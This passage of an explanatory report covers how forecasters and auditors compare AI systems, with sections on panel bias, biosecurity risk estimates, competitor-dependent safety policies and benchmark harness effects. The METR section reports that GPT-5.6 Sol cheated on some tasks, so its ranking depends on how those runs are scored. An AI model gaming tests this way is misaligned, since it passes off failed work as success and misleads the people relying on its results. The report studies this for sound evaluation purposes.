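|---|---|---|
| 20 forecasters asked about A | 62% | |
| 20 forecasters asked about B | | 55% |
| The same answers, scaled to total 100% | 53% | 47% |
| Separate forecasts | 54% | 46% |

The organiser scales the answers by dividing each one by their total, so A's chance is 62/117, or 53%. A client who had asked only one of the two questions would have concluded either that A was the clear favourite or that B was a slight favourite, depending on which question they asked.

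The excess of 17 points suggests that each half gave too much weight to the system in its question, as the model with a default standard predicts for two strong systems. Discrepancies of this size occurred in the throwing game that Rose and colleagues ran, in which exactly one player in each pair could win. Before the first round, players put their chance of winning at 62.3% on average with easy objects and 44.4% with hard ones, so the two players' answers totalled about 125% and 89% on average. These students were judging themselves, so egocentrism probably added to any effect of the wording.

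Before attributing the excess to the wording, the organiser should rule out several other causes. One is sampling, because the two groups contain different people. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 15 points, the total from two groups of 20 has a standard error of about 4.7 points, and chance would rarely produce an excess of 17. With five people in each group, the standard error is 9.5 points, and chance could easily produce that excess.

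Ties can push the total above 100% if forecasters read "beat" as "do at least as well as", because both halves then count a tie as a win. With 200 bugs, the chance of a tie is about 2%, too small to explain the excess. Ties would matter more in a test of ten bugs.

The two halves may also have read the question differently. Those asked about A might imagine it running inside its developer's own programming software, while those asked about B imagine the same advantage for B. Both could then be right about the test they had in mind. Asking each forecaster to describe the test in a sentence would reveal any such difference.

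Some forecasters may have intended the excess. *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015) argues that a forecaster who knows their model is imperfect can do better by offering odds that total more than one, with the size of the excess indicating how certain they are of the model. Bookmakers' odds also total more than one, though mostly to make a profit. The organiser should therefore ask forecasters for probabilities rather than the odds at which they would bet.

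Finally, the organiser can create a discrepancy by using the wrong kind of average. Suppose each half contains one person who favours A at 80% and one who favours B at 80%. The ordinary average is 50% for each system, which correctly totals 100%. The geometric mean, the square root of the two answers' product, is 40% for each system, which totals only 80% even though every forecaster was consistent.

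### Why scaling needs a test

Scaling makes the answers add up to 100%, but they may still be wrong. It assumes that both halves inflated their answers by the same factor. If they instead added the same number of points, the organiser should subtract 8.5 points from each answer, which gives A 53.5%. The two methods give nearly the same result here, but if the answers were 90% and 40%, scaling would give A 69% and subtraction would give it 75%. If one half made the whole error, for example by misreading the question, neither method would be correct.

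The agreement between 53% and 54% is mildly reassuring, but the same people produced both figures. If they all know too little about B, both figures may be wrong in the same direction.

Only results can show which figure to use. Over many contests, the organiser can calculate Brier scores for the original answers, the scaled answers and the chances implied by separate forecasts. To distinguish a true win rate of 53% from one of 62% by two standard errors, the organiser would need about 120 contests in which the panel gave similar answers. Distinguishing 53% from 54% would take about 10,000, so that difference isn't worth much time.

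### Forecasts that rise and fall together

The 54% figure depends on the assumption that errors about A and B are independent. A forecaster can give the same two separate forecasts and a quite different direct answer without being biased, because the separate forecasts don't include information about how the two scores move together.

On another test, a forecaster might expect A to score 12 and B to score 10, with a standard deviation of 4 for each. If the distributions are bell curves, the square root in Thurstone's formula gives the standard deviation of A's lead. Each σ is now the standard deviation of a forecast, and *r* is the correlation between the forecaster's errors about the two systems. If *r* is 0, the standard deviation of the lead is 5.7, and A has a 64% chance of leading. If *r* is 0.8, the standard deviation falls to 2.5, and A's chance rises to 79%.

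The errors may correlate because the forecaster is unsure how hard the test will be. The test's difficulty would raise or lower both scores together, leaving A about 2 points ahead. Most of the uncertainty about each score would then not affect which score is higher. Errors can also correlate negatively. If two companies compete for scarce chips, one may score higher than expected when the other scores lower. A correlation of −0.5 would reduce A's chance of scoring higher to 61%.

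Forecasters need to state the dependence because nobody can recover it from the separate distributions. One way to elicit it is to ask, "Suppose you learned that B had scored 14, four points more than you expected. What would you now expect A to score?" A forecaster who still says 12 is treating the errors as independent. One who says 15.2 has raised the forecast for A by 3.2 points after a 4-point surprise, which implies a correlation of 0.8 when the two standard deviations are equal.

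In the panel of 40, a correlation of 0.8 would raise A's implied chance from 54% to 59%, and one of 0.89 would raise it to 62%. The half of the panel asked about A may therefore have been consistent with its separate forecasts. Correlation can't explain the other half's answer of 55% for B, because with bell curves and a higher expected score for A, B's chance can't exceed 50% at any correlation. Dependence also can't explain why the two answers total 117%, because both halves judged the same contest.

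### How little "twice as risky" says

A contest between capable systems usually has a winner, but in most years neither system will cause a catastrophe. For rare harms, forecasters usually compare small probabilities, and the ratio between them can give a very different impression from the difference, as it did with the rates of harmful medical advice. Some forecasters compare odds instead. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the odds ratio is one system's odds divided by the other's. In each row of this table, A is "twice as risky" as B.

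| Risk from A | Risk from B | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002% | 0.001% | 0.001 points | 2 | 2.00 |
| 2% | 1% | 1 point | 2 | 2.02 |
| 80% | 40% | 40 points | 2 | 6.00 |

A client can't tell from the ratio alone whether A adds one chance in 100,000 or two chances in five. For rare events, the odds ratio is almost the same, so quoting it doesn't help either. The client also needs at least one of the two risks, known as the baseline.

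In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters gave baseline estimates of the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then gave new estimates for thirteen scenarios in which AI had gained a particular capability.

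The median expert put the baseline at 0.3% a year. If AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, the estimate rose to 1.5%, five times the baseline and 1.2 percentage points above it. In another scenario, where AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, the median was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies guarded against attempts to trick their models into unsafe answers and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the safeguards would remove about nine tenths of the added risk.

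*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates a narrower risk, an epidemic caused by a terrorist acting alone. In its scenario, AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and a study of operational risk also finds significant results. The annual risk would then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The ratio of six is higher than the institute's five, but the difference of 0.5 points is less than half the institute's. The report equates this increase with about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies roughly two million deaths per epidemic. A client who cares about total harm also needs an estimate of deaths per epidemic, because two systems can have the same chance of causing an epidemic but differ in how deadly it would be.

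One group of forecasters can predict a larger effect than another when the effect is measured as a difference, but a smaller one when it is measured as a ratio. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, asked 77 people to predict the results of a laboratory trial run by the nonprofit Active Site. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in making a virus, using either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The virologists' median predictions were success rates of 30% without the models and 40% with them. The median predictions of superforecasters, people with strong records of accurate predictions, were 8% and 16%. The virologists' medians therefore imply a larger difference than the superforecasters' (10 percentage points, compared with 8) but a smaller ratio (1.3, compared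 with 2).

The trial's results can also be used to check separate forecasts. Across all 77 respondents, the median forecasts were 12% without language models and 27% with them. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2% respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant. The forecasters overestimated both rates, but they overestimated the rate with language models by much more, so their implied comparison, that language models would more than double the rate, was also wrong.

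Parry and colleagues then asked about a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with language models and 5% without. Given that result, the respondents' median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak caused by humans rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. They evidently thought that a system could make novices five times as successful in the laboratory while only about doubling the risk of an outbreak. An evaluator who assumed that risk rises in proportion to capability would have estimated a fivefold increase.

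### Checking forecasts of rare harms

Baseline and conditional forecasts can be checked against each other. A forecaster's baseline should be the average of the risk if the capability arrives and the risk if it doesn't, with each weighted by its probability:

baseline = *p* × risk with the capability + (1 − *p*) × risk without it

If the baseline is 0.3% and the risk with the capability is 1.5%, *p* can't exceed 20%, because a higher figure would make the risk without the capability negative. Medians from a panel may not satisfy this limit exactly, since different people may give the median answer to each question. The institute's figures are still within the limit, because most of its experts expected the capability to arrive after 2030.

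They were wrong about the date. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model could already match top virologists on the test in April 2025. An expert who accepted that result and stood by their conditional forecast should have raised their estimate for 2028 from 0.3% towards 1.5%. Parry and colleagues began their survey after that, and their respondents' median was again 0.3%, for a slightly broader event. Their panel was different and its members may not have known about o3, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it gives some reason to doubt that people's conditional forecasts predict what they will believe once the condition is met.

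A conditional forecast also doesn't isolate the effect of one capability. News that AI had matched the virologists would suggest that AI was improving quickly in other ways, and the experts' 1.5% may include the risk from those improvements.

The reversed question needs different wording for rare harms. If an organiser asks half the panel whether A will cause more epidemics than B this year, and asks the other half the reverse, both halves should give answers near zero, because most likely neither system will cause any. A better question is, "If exactly one of these systems contributes to such an epidemic this year, what is the chance that it is A?" The other half gets the same question about B, and the two answers should total 100%. If A's risk is 0.2%, B's is 0.1% and the two are independent, the correct answer for A is 67%. The answers give only the ratio of the two risks, so the panel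 still has to estimate the baseline separately.

The units on the answer form also affect the answers. A box that asks for a percentage may discourage answers far below 1%, while a list of very unlikely events may encourage them. Members of the public have given enormously different estimates of the same rare risk when asked for a percentage rather than a "1 in X" chance. An organiser should therefore use the same units for both systems and perhaps try a second set of units on part of the panel.

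Because rare harms seldom provide outcomes to score against, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose scoring forecasters on how well they predict other forecasters' answers. In one of their studies, forecasters scored this way were as accurate as those scored on real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. The method is promising, but it could reward a shared bias. If everyone asked about A overrates A, a forecaster who wants to match their answers should overrate it too. An organiser could try scoring forecasters asked about A against 100% minus the answer from those asked about B, and vice versa. This would give forecasters a reason to think about the other system, but the variant would need testing.

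### Returning the answers to the panel

Discrepancies can be large even when one person makes all the judgments. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers to compare the value of nine grants from a large charitable funder. In one method, they compared pairs of grants, and software turned the answers into a single scale. In the other, they compared each grant with a reference grant from the same category, then compared the reference grants with a year of work by Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher.

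Researchers gave ranges that they were 90% sure contained the answer. A researcher's two ranges for the same grant often did not overlap, which surprised Sempere. Both methods asked for relative judgments, so this was not a gap between direct and separate elicitation. Apparently, just changing what the researchers compared each grant with changed their answers greatly. Or they may have found both tasks hard and answered carelessly. One described filling in the second form as painful.

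Sempere then showed the researchers their two sets of results, asked for a best guess, and held an hour's discussion. Afterwards, the ranges from different researchers mostly overlapped, but this is less impressive because some of the ranges were very wide. On a scale where all the grants together were worth about 100 units, one researcher's range for a single grant ran from 0.1 to 1,000 and another's from 48 to 90. Sempere treats the convergence as weak evidence of accuracy, since the researchers may have learned from each other or given in to social pressure. An independent group's estimates would help distinguish these explanations, but he did not collect any.

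The experiment also showed a limit of ratios. Some researchers thought that certain grants might have done harm, and "three times as valuable" doesn't make sense when one of the values may be zero or negative. Sempere's attempt to combine the estimates with a geometric mean also failed because some values were negative. The same problem can arise with AI risk, since a system that helps defenders more than attackers may lower the total risk. Forecasters could still estimate the difference between its added risk and a rival's, but a ratio would be meaningless.

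For important decisions, Sempere prefers to estimate the outcome itself, one step at a time. For example, he estimates how much the work of GovAI, a centre for research on AI governance, reduces existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster. He combines a 12% chance that someone builds human-level AI before 2030, a 30% chance that this happens in Britain, a 90% chance that DeepMind builds it, and a rise from 50% to 55%, due to GovAI's efforts, in the chance that it goes well. He arrives at a reduction of about 0.08%. Multiplying the three chances by the five-point rise gives 0.16%, so he seems to have also multiplied by the initial 50%. A reader can find that slip because he shows every step, whereas it would be invisible in a single judgment that one grant is three times as valuable as another. This supports his case for the method.

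Parry and colleagues also surveyed their panel again three months after the first survey, once the forecasters had learned the trial's results and seen each other's forecasts. Of the 77 forecasters, 65 answered again. Their estimates of outbreak risk moved closer together, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Because everyone received both kinds of information, nobody can tell how much of the agreement came from the evidence and how much from the other forecasts. To separate the two effects, a panel should share reasons and evidence first, collect new answers, and only then reveal the other forecasts.

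### What people learn from results

Discussion may help forecasters reconsider a particular comparison, but a regular panel would also hope to improve with practice. *How egocentrism and optimism change in response to feedback in repeated competitions* (Rose and Windschitl, 2008) tested whether people do. Pairs of students played several rounds of trivia, and each student was told both players' scores after every round. Rose and colleagues' throwing game, four years later, had a similar design. The table gives the shared-circumstance effect in percentage points (easy minus hard).

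| Contest | First round | Last round | New tasks afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, new categories each round, 3 rounds | 35.7 | 33.7 | |
| Trivia, same categories, 3 rounds | 25.7 | 20.8 | |
| Trivia, same two categories, 6 rounds (25 students) | 18.9 | 9.5 | |
| Trivia, another two categories, 6 rounds (54 students) | 25.5 | 9.2 | 36.8 |
| Throwing, same two objects, 6 rounds (50 students) | 17.9 | 7.0 | 8.4 |

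Feedback made almost no difference when the categories changed every round, but the effect fell by half or more when they stayed the same for six rounds, though in the smaller of those two experiments the decline could have been due to chance. But when students who had played six rounds on fast food chains and films of the 1950s judged their chances in ten new categories, the effect was as large as it usually is among people who have never played the game.

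Rose and Windschitl think the students probably became more certain of what this opponent knew about fast food and old films, and so gave that knowledge more weight. They doubt that the students had learned a general rule about considering the opponent. On a new subject, the students were unsure again and went back to relying on what they knew about themselves. This rational discounting of uncertain knowledge would explain both why they improved and why the improvement didn't carry over to the new subject.

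The throwing game looks more encouraging. Students threw an easy object, such as a beanbag, and a hard one, such as a paper plate, at a target. The effect fell from 17.9 points to 10.9 after one round, and it stayed low when the researchers introduced new objects. Rose and colleagues suggest that people who watch a paper plate veer off course can see that it would do the same for any thrower, whereas getting a trivia question wrong doesn't show them why it was hard.

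The evidence that this learning transferred is weaker than it looks. Each student took two practice throws with every new object in front of the opponent, so both had fresh information about the other. Students also expected to score only 3.9 points more with the easy new objects than with the hard ones, compared with 6.3 points for the original objects at the start. A smaller difference in difficulty should produce a smaller effect even without learning. Dividing the effect by the expected difference roughly corrects for this and gives 2.8 in the first round, 0.9 in the last and 2.1 for the new objects, so most of the bias may have come back. The weight that students gave to the opponent's expected score followed the same pattern, strengthening from −0.35 to −0.84 over the six rounds and then weakening to −0.45 with the new objects.

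The paired players' answers also never added up to 100%. In the last round, players gave themselves an average 59.7% chance of winning with the easy object and 52.7% with the hard one, so each pair's total averaged about 119% and 105%. The gap between easy and hard had narrowed mainly because players became more confident about the hard object, while their overconfidence about the easy one hardly changed.

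Neither experiment involved professional forecasters or AI, but the results suggest that a panel with long practice at comparing AI systems on programming tasks could still misjudge its first comparison on biology tasks. The organiser should split the panel again for each new kind of test. When results arrive, forecasters should see both systems' scores together, with an explanation of what made the test hard or easy for both.

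## How auditors can test a claim to be safer or more capable than a rival

An auditor checking a company's claim to be safer or more capable than a rival usually has to decide before any result can show whether the claim is true, whereas forecasters can wait for the outcome of a contest. The auditor's decision can matter in practice because some AI developers have tied their safety measures to what their competitors do.

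### Safety rules that depend on competitors

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The February 2026 rewrite, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. The table summarises that appendix as of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

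| Situation | Evidence that Anthropic needs | What Anthropic then promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make the same argument | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and to delay if necessary |
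| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and would cost Anthropic no more | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also uses the term if AI progress has doubled in speed and automated research plausibly accounts for much of the increase.

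The policy doesn't define a "significant" lead in months or test points. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations applies. The first promise requires clear evidence of a lead, so Anthropic tends not to be bound by it when it knows little about a rival. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but that would be at its own discretion.

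The first situation also requires a judgment about a whole group of competitors. Suppose there are five, and each has an independent 10% chance of soon building a highly capable model. Each one is unlikely to succeed, but the chance that all five fail is only 0.9^5, or about 59%, which is not clear evidence that none will succeed. An auditor should therefore ask for an estimate for each competitor.

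Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of its scaling policy, normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the assessment if the decision to go ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. If Anthropic relies on that argument while judging industry-wide risk to be high, it must report what it knows about its competitors' capabilities and safeguards and how the comparison affected its assessment.

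Anthropic's main reason for the change is that if one careful company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* gives another reason. Under the old policy, reaching a capability threshold triggered expensive measures or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it had reached one. Under the new policy, Anthropic may now instead have an incentive not to declare a significant lead, because doing so can oblige it to delay. An auditor could compare what the company tells customers about its lead with what it writes in its risk reports.

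The dependence on competitors is not entirely new. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account by someone who pushed for the change, points out that Anthropic had always warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a system with dangerous capabilities but without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the adjustment publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

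OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the company's safeguards are sufficient, and company leadership makes the final decision. When the group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose, it relies on public evidence of those companies' safeguards.

The requirement to stay more protective than the other developer sets a low bar if that developer is very careless. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 99% of dangerous requests and a rival released an equally capable model that blocked 60%, OpenAI could lower its rate to 61% and still be more protective. Its model would then answer 39 times as many dangerous requests as before. The condition about overall risk might rule this out, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it was met.

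Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this rule soon after OpenAI introduced it. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a new version of the framework was coming. OpenAI was still applying the April 2025 version in late October, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026).

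The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lets companies that sign it show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs can skip some work, including independent outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company makes this judgment itself and has to justify it to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these rules.

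To use a model as the reference, a company must know enough about its design, abilities and safeguards, and must have no good reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must not score noticeably higher than the reference on relevant capability tests or differ from it in any known way that would foreseeably raise the risk. A company can meet these conditions most easily with an earlier model of its own, because competitors rarely reveal enough about theirs.

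### What each side's evidence leaves out

A developer has mostly public evidence about a rival's system, and even the internal evidence about its own system can be hard to interpret. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out that its own model, Claude Opus 4.6, had crossed one of the company's thresholds required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Judging whether a competitor's model had crossed that threshold would presumably be even harder.

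According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI had suspended training of its most capable models to work on safety, one of the choices it said it had to make without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. It proposed common capability limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code.

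Part of the problem with perplexity is arithmetical. Models read text in chunks called tokens, and different models divide the same text differently:

perplexity = exp(−log probability of the text / number of tokens)

Perplexity, for which lower is better, depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models both give a passage a log probability of −500, so they predict it equally well. One divides the passage into 250 tokens and gets a perplexity of exp(2), or 7.4. The other divides it into 200 tokens and gets exp(2.5), or 12.2. An auditor who compared the published figures would think the first model was much better. Dividing the log probability by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this error, provided both companies used the same text.

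External review can test only part of a comparison between rivals. Anthropic plans to give outside reviewers nearly complete copies of its risk reports, and requires this review when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves important information out of the public version. The reviewers can then check Anthropic's evidence about itself, but Anthropic can't show them a competitor's confidential files. Its conflict-of-interest rules focus on ties to Anthropic, but someone who reviews a comparison should have no financial interest in the competitor either.

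An auditor could test the claim much better with confidential access to both companies. If the rival refuses access, the auditor can still estimate a plausible range for the rival's result and check whether the claim holds across the whole range.

### What to ask for

To test a claim about two systems, an auditor should request:

- separate results for each system on the same tasks, with the same tools, time limits and safeguards;
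- the evidence behind each result, including who ran the test, on which version, how many times, and what they left unpublished;
- the uncertainty of each result;
- the comparison in both directions, from different assessors, to reveal any bias towards the system named first.

Matching the conditions is difficult because companies can test their own models in ways that outsiders can't. OpenAI tests for dangerous capabilities with a version of the model that rarely refuses, using the strongest settings and the best available tools. It normally has only the public version of a rival's model, which may refuse the same tasks. This table uses invented numbers to show what share of a set of dangerous tasks each model completes.

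| | Refusals removed | As sold to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's model | 60% | 5% |
| Rival's model | Unknown | 20% |

Comparing the developer's result without safeguards (60%) with the rival's result with safeguards (20%) makes the developer's model look three times as dangerous. Comparing the two results with safeguards (5% and 20%) makes it look a quarter as dangerous. Only the second comparison tests both models under the same conditions, but it applies to ordinary customers, not to someone who steals a model and strips out its safeguards. To assess that threat, the auditor also needs the rival's result without safeguards.

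The number of tests also matters. Suppose a developer finds that its own model gave dangerous help in 10 of 2,000 attempts, or 0.5%, and a rival's model did so in 1 of 100, or 1%. The developer announces that its model is half as dangerous. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.2% to 0.9% for the developer's model, but about 0.03% to 5.4% for the rival's. If both models had a true rate of 0.5%, the rival's model would give dangerous help at least once in 100 attempts 39% of the time. The developer would need about 2,400 attempts with each model to distinguish rates of 0.5% and 1% by two standard errors.

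The auditor should choose the tasks or draw them at random. If the developer chose tasks on which it already knew its model did well, more attempts would not correct the bias. The auditor should ask for both the raw results and the final estimates, because assessors may have moved their estimate of a poorly known rival's risk towards the average.

### Astra's two scores on one test

Test conditions can greatly affect a model's score. In ARC-AGI-3, AI systems have to work out how to solve unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 using two different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and manages the information the model receives. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company. It scored 99.9% with the Provider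 Adapter harness, which used features that OpenAI had designed for managing Astra's context, the material it can draw on at each step.

In July the foundation had reported 30.16% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

| Astra's harness | Astra's score | Lead over Opus 5 | Ratio to Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.7% | 32.5 points | 2.1 |
| Provider Adapter | 99.9% | 69.7 points | 3.3 |

Astra scores higher than Opus 5 with either harness, so the claim that it does better on this test holds, but the claim that it does "three times as well" depends on which harness is used. The foundation treats the Standard score as the like-for-like figure. The ratio from the other harness compares Astra using software suited to it with Opus 5 lacking the equivalent.

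An auditor would want to know how Opus 5 performs with software that Anthropic has designed for it. If that software added 37.2 points, as such software did for Astra, Opus 5 would score 67.4% and Astra's lead would still be 32.5 points. If it multiplied the score by the same factor as for Astra, Opus 5 would reach 48.1% and the lead would be 51.8 points. Nobody can derive the actual score from Astra's results, so someone has to test Opus 5 with its own software.

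The 99.9% figure can still be useful to a customer who can buy Astra with OpenAI's software. That customer may care more about what the whole package can do than about how much the model contributes. The fair comparison would then be with the best package that each rival sells.

The ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts successes or shortfalls. On the Standard harness, Astra falls 37.3 points short of a perfect score, a little over half of Opus 5's shortfall of 69.8 points. On the Provider Adapter harness, Astra falls 0.1 points short, so Opus 5's shortfall is about 700 times as large. A company could truthfully quote 2.1 or 3.3 as the ratio of scores, or 700 as the ratio of shortfalls, so the auditor should ask for the scores themselves.

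### A ranking that depends on cheating

Astra kept its lead on both harnesses, but a scoring rule can also change which system comes first. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each using a different way to score runs in which the model cheated. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours.

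| Time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | Ratio to Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 11.3 hours | 0.94 |
| 71 hours | 5.9 |
| Over 270 hours | Over 22 |

Sol is slightly behind on the lowest figure and far ahead on the other two. The horizon is lower if runs that involved cheating count as failures and higher if they count as successes. METR called none of the three figures robust, so an auditor should conclude that they don't establish which model is ahead. Choosing the middle figure as a compromise would put Sol clearly ahead without justification.

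The auditor should also check how METR treated any cheating by Opus 4.6. If METR counted Sol's cheating as failure and Opus 4.6's as success, the ratio would partly measure the difference in scoring rules. Even if METR applied the same rule to both, a gap of 0.7 hours is much too small to support a claim when the figures are this uncertain.

The right rule for scoring cheating depends on what the client wants to know. A client who needs a model to do honest work unsupervised should count cheating as failure, since a program that only appears to pass its tests is useless to them. A client concerned about danger may learn more from a separate count of how often each model cheated and how. Skill at getting around rules could be a hazard even where it produces no useful work, and it may not show up in a time horizon under any of these rules. Whatever the purpose, the auditor should choose the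 rule before seeing which model it favours.

### Why "safer" may not be safe enough

An auditor may confirm that a company's model is safer than a rival's and still have good reason to oppose the company's release of it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi similarly thinks Anthropic can be the best of the available companies and still fall short of what the situation demands.

Suppose a rival's model has a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and a new model has a 0.8% chance. The new model is safer, but its effect on the total risk depends on what people would do without it:

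- If both models are in use and their risks are independent, the total is 1 − (0.99 × 0.992), or about 1.8%.
- If the new model helps only people who would have succeeded with the rival's model anyway, the total stays at 1%.
- If the new model completely replaces the rival's, the total falls to 0.8%.

If the highest acceptable risk is 0.1%, all three outcomes are unacceptable. In each case, the company could accurately describe its model as safer, even when releasing the model nearly doubles the danger.

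Marginal-risk arguments usually assume something like the second outcome. An auditor should therefore ask for evidence that people who want to misuse the new model could do the same harm with the rival model. The rival model might be more expensive, available in fewer countries or harder to connect to other software. Its developer might also withdraw it or improve its safeguards next month, which would make the new model the easier one to misuse.

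Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring both kinds of judgment. Its risk reports must assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, and the company has promised to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even if its own contribution is relatively small. That promise doesn't prevent a release, but readers would learn about the absolute risk, which a comparison leaves out.

Relative findings are still useful for choosing between systems. A hospital choosing between two medical assistants should know which makes fewer dangerous errors, though it should also consider using neither. A comparison can also show that better protection is possible. If a rival blocks more attacks at the same cost, a developer has little excuse not to do the same, which is the idea behind the last row of Anthropic's table.

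A comparison can establish that a model is safe enough if there is independent evidence about the model it is compared with. If good evidence shows that an older model's risk is below 0.1%, and a new model is no riskier in the same use, the new model's risk is also below 0.1%. The EU code relies on this reasoning when it requires a suitable reference model. The conclusion could be wrong if the evidence about the older model is weak, or if people use the new model in ways that nobody tried with the old one.

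### Grading several companies together

Some evaluations don't use one company as the standard for judging another. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts grade leading AI companies. The Winter 2025 edition covered eight companies in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and plans for preventing existential disasters.

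The experts had evidence about all the companies, but this was still separate elicitation because they graded each one against a fixed standard instead of ranking it against the others. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged those results to get each company's overall grade. The highest overall grade was a C+, so readers could see how the top company did against the standard, which a ranking would not have shown.

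The evidence still varied from company to company because the institute used public material and a questionnaire that some companies did not answer. A poor grade may therefore reflect poor safety, poor disclosure or both. Companies that disclose little arguably deserve a low grade for openness, but an auditor who wants to know which company's model is more dangerous needs to assess safety separately from disclosure.

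Averages can also hide a serious weakness. On a scale where an A is worth 4 points, a B 3 and an F zero, a company with five As and one F averages 3.3, while a company with six Bs averages 3.0. The first company ranks higher even if its F is for preventing catastrophes. The auditor should look at the grades for each area and decide which low grades cannot be offset by high ones elsewhere.

The experts' individual grades matter too, because a company's average depends on which experts graded it. Suppose two lenient experts give both companies 3 points and a strict one gives both 1 point, so each company averages 2.3. If the strict expert skips one company, that company's average rises to 3.0 and it appears to be ahead, although no expert thought it was better. An auditor can avoid this by using only the experts who graded both companies, subtracting one grade from the other for each expert,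 and averaging the differences.
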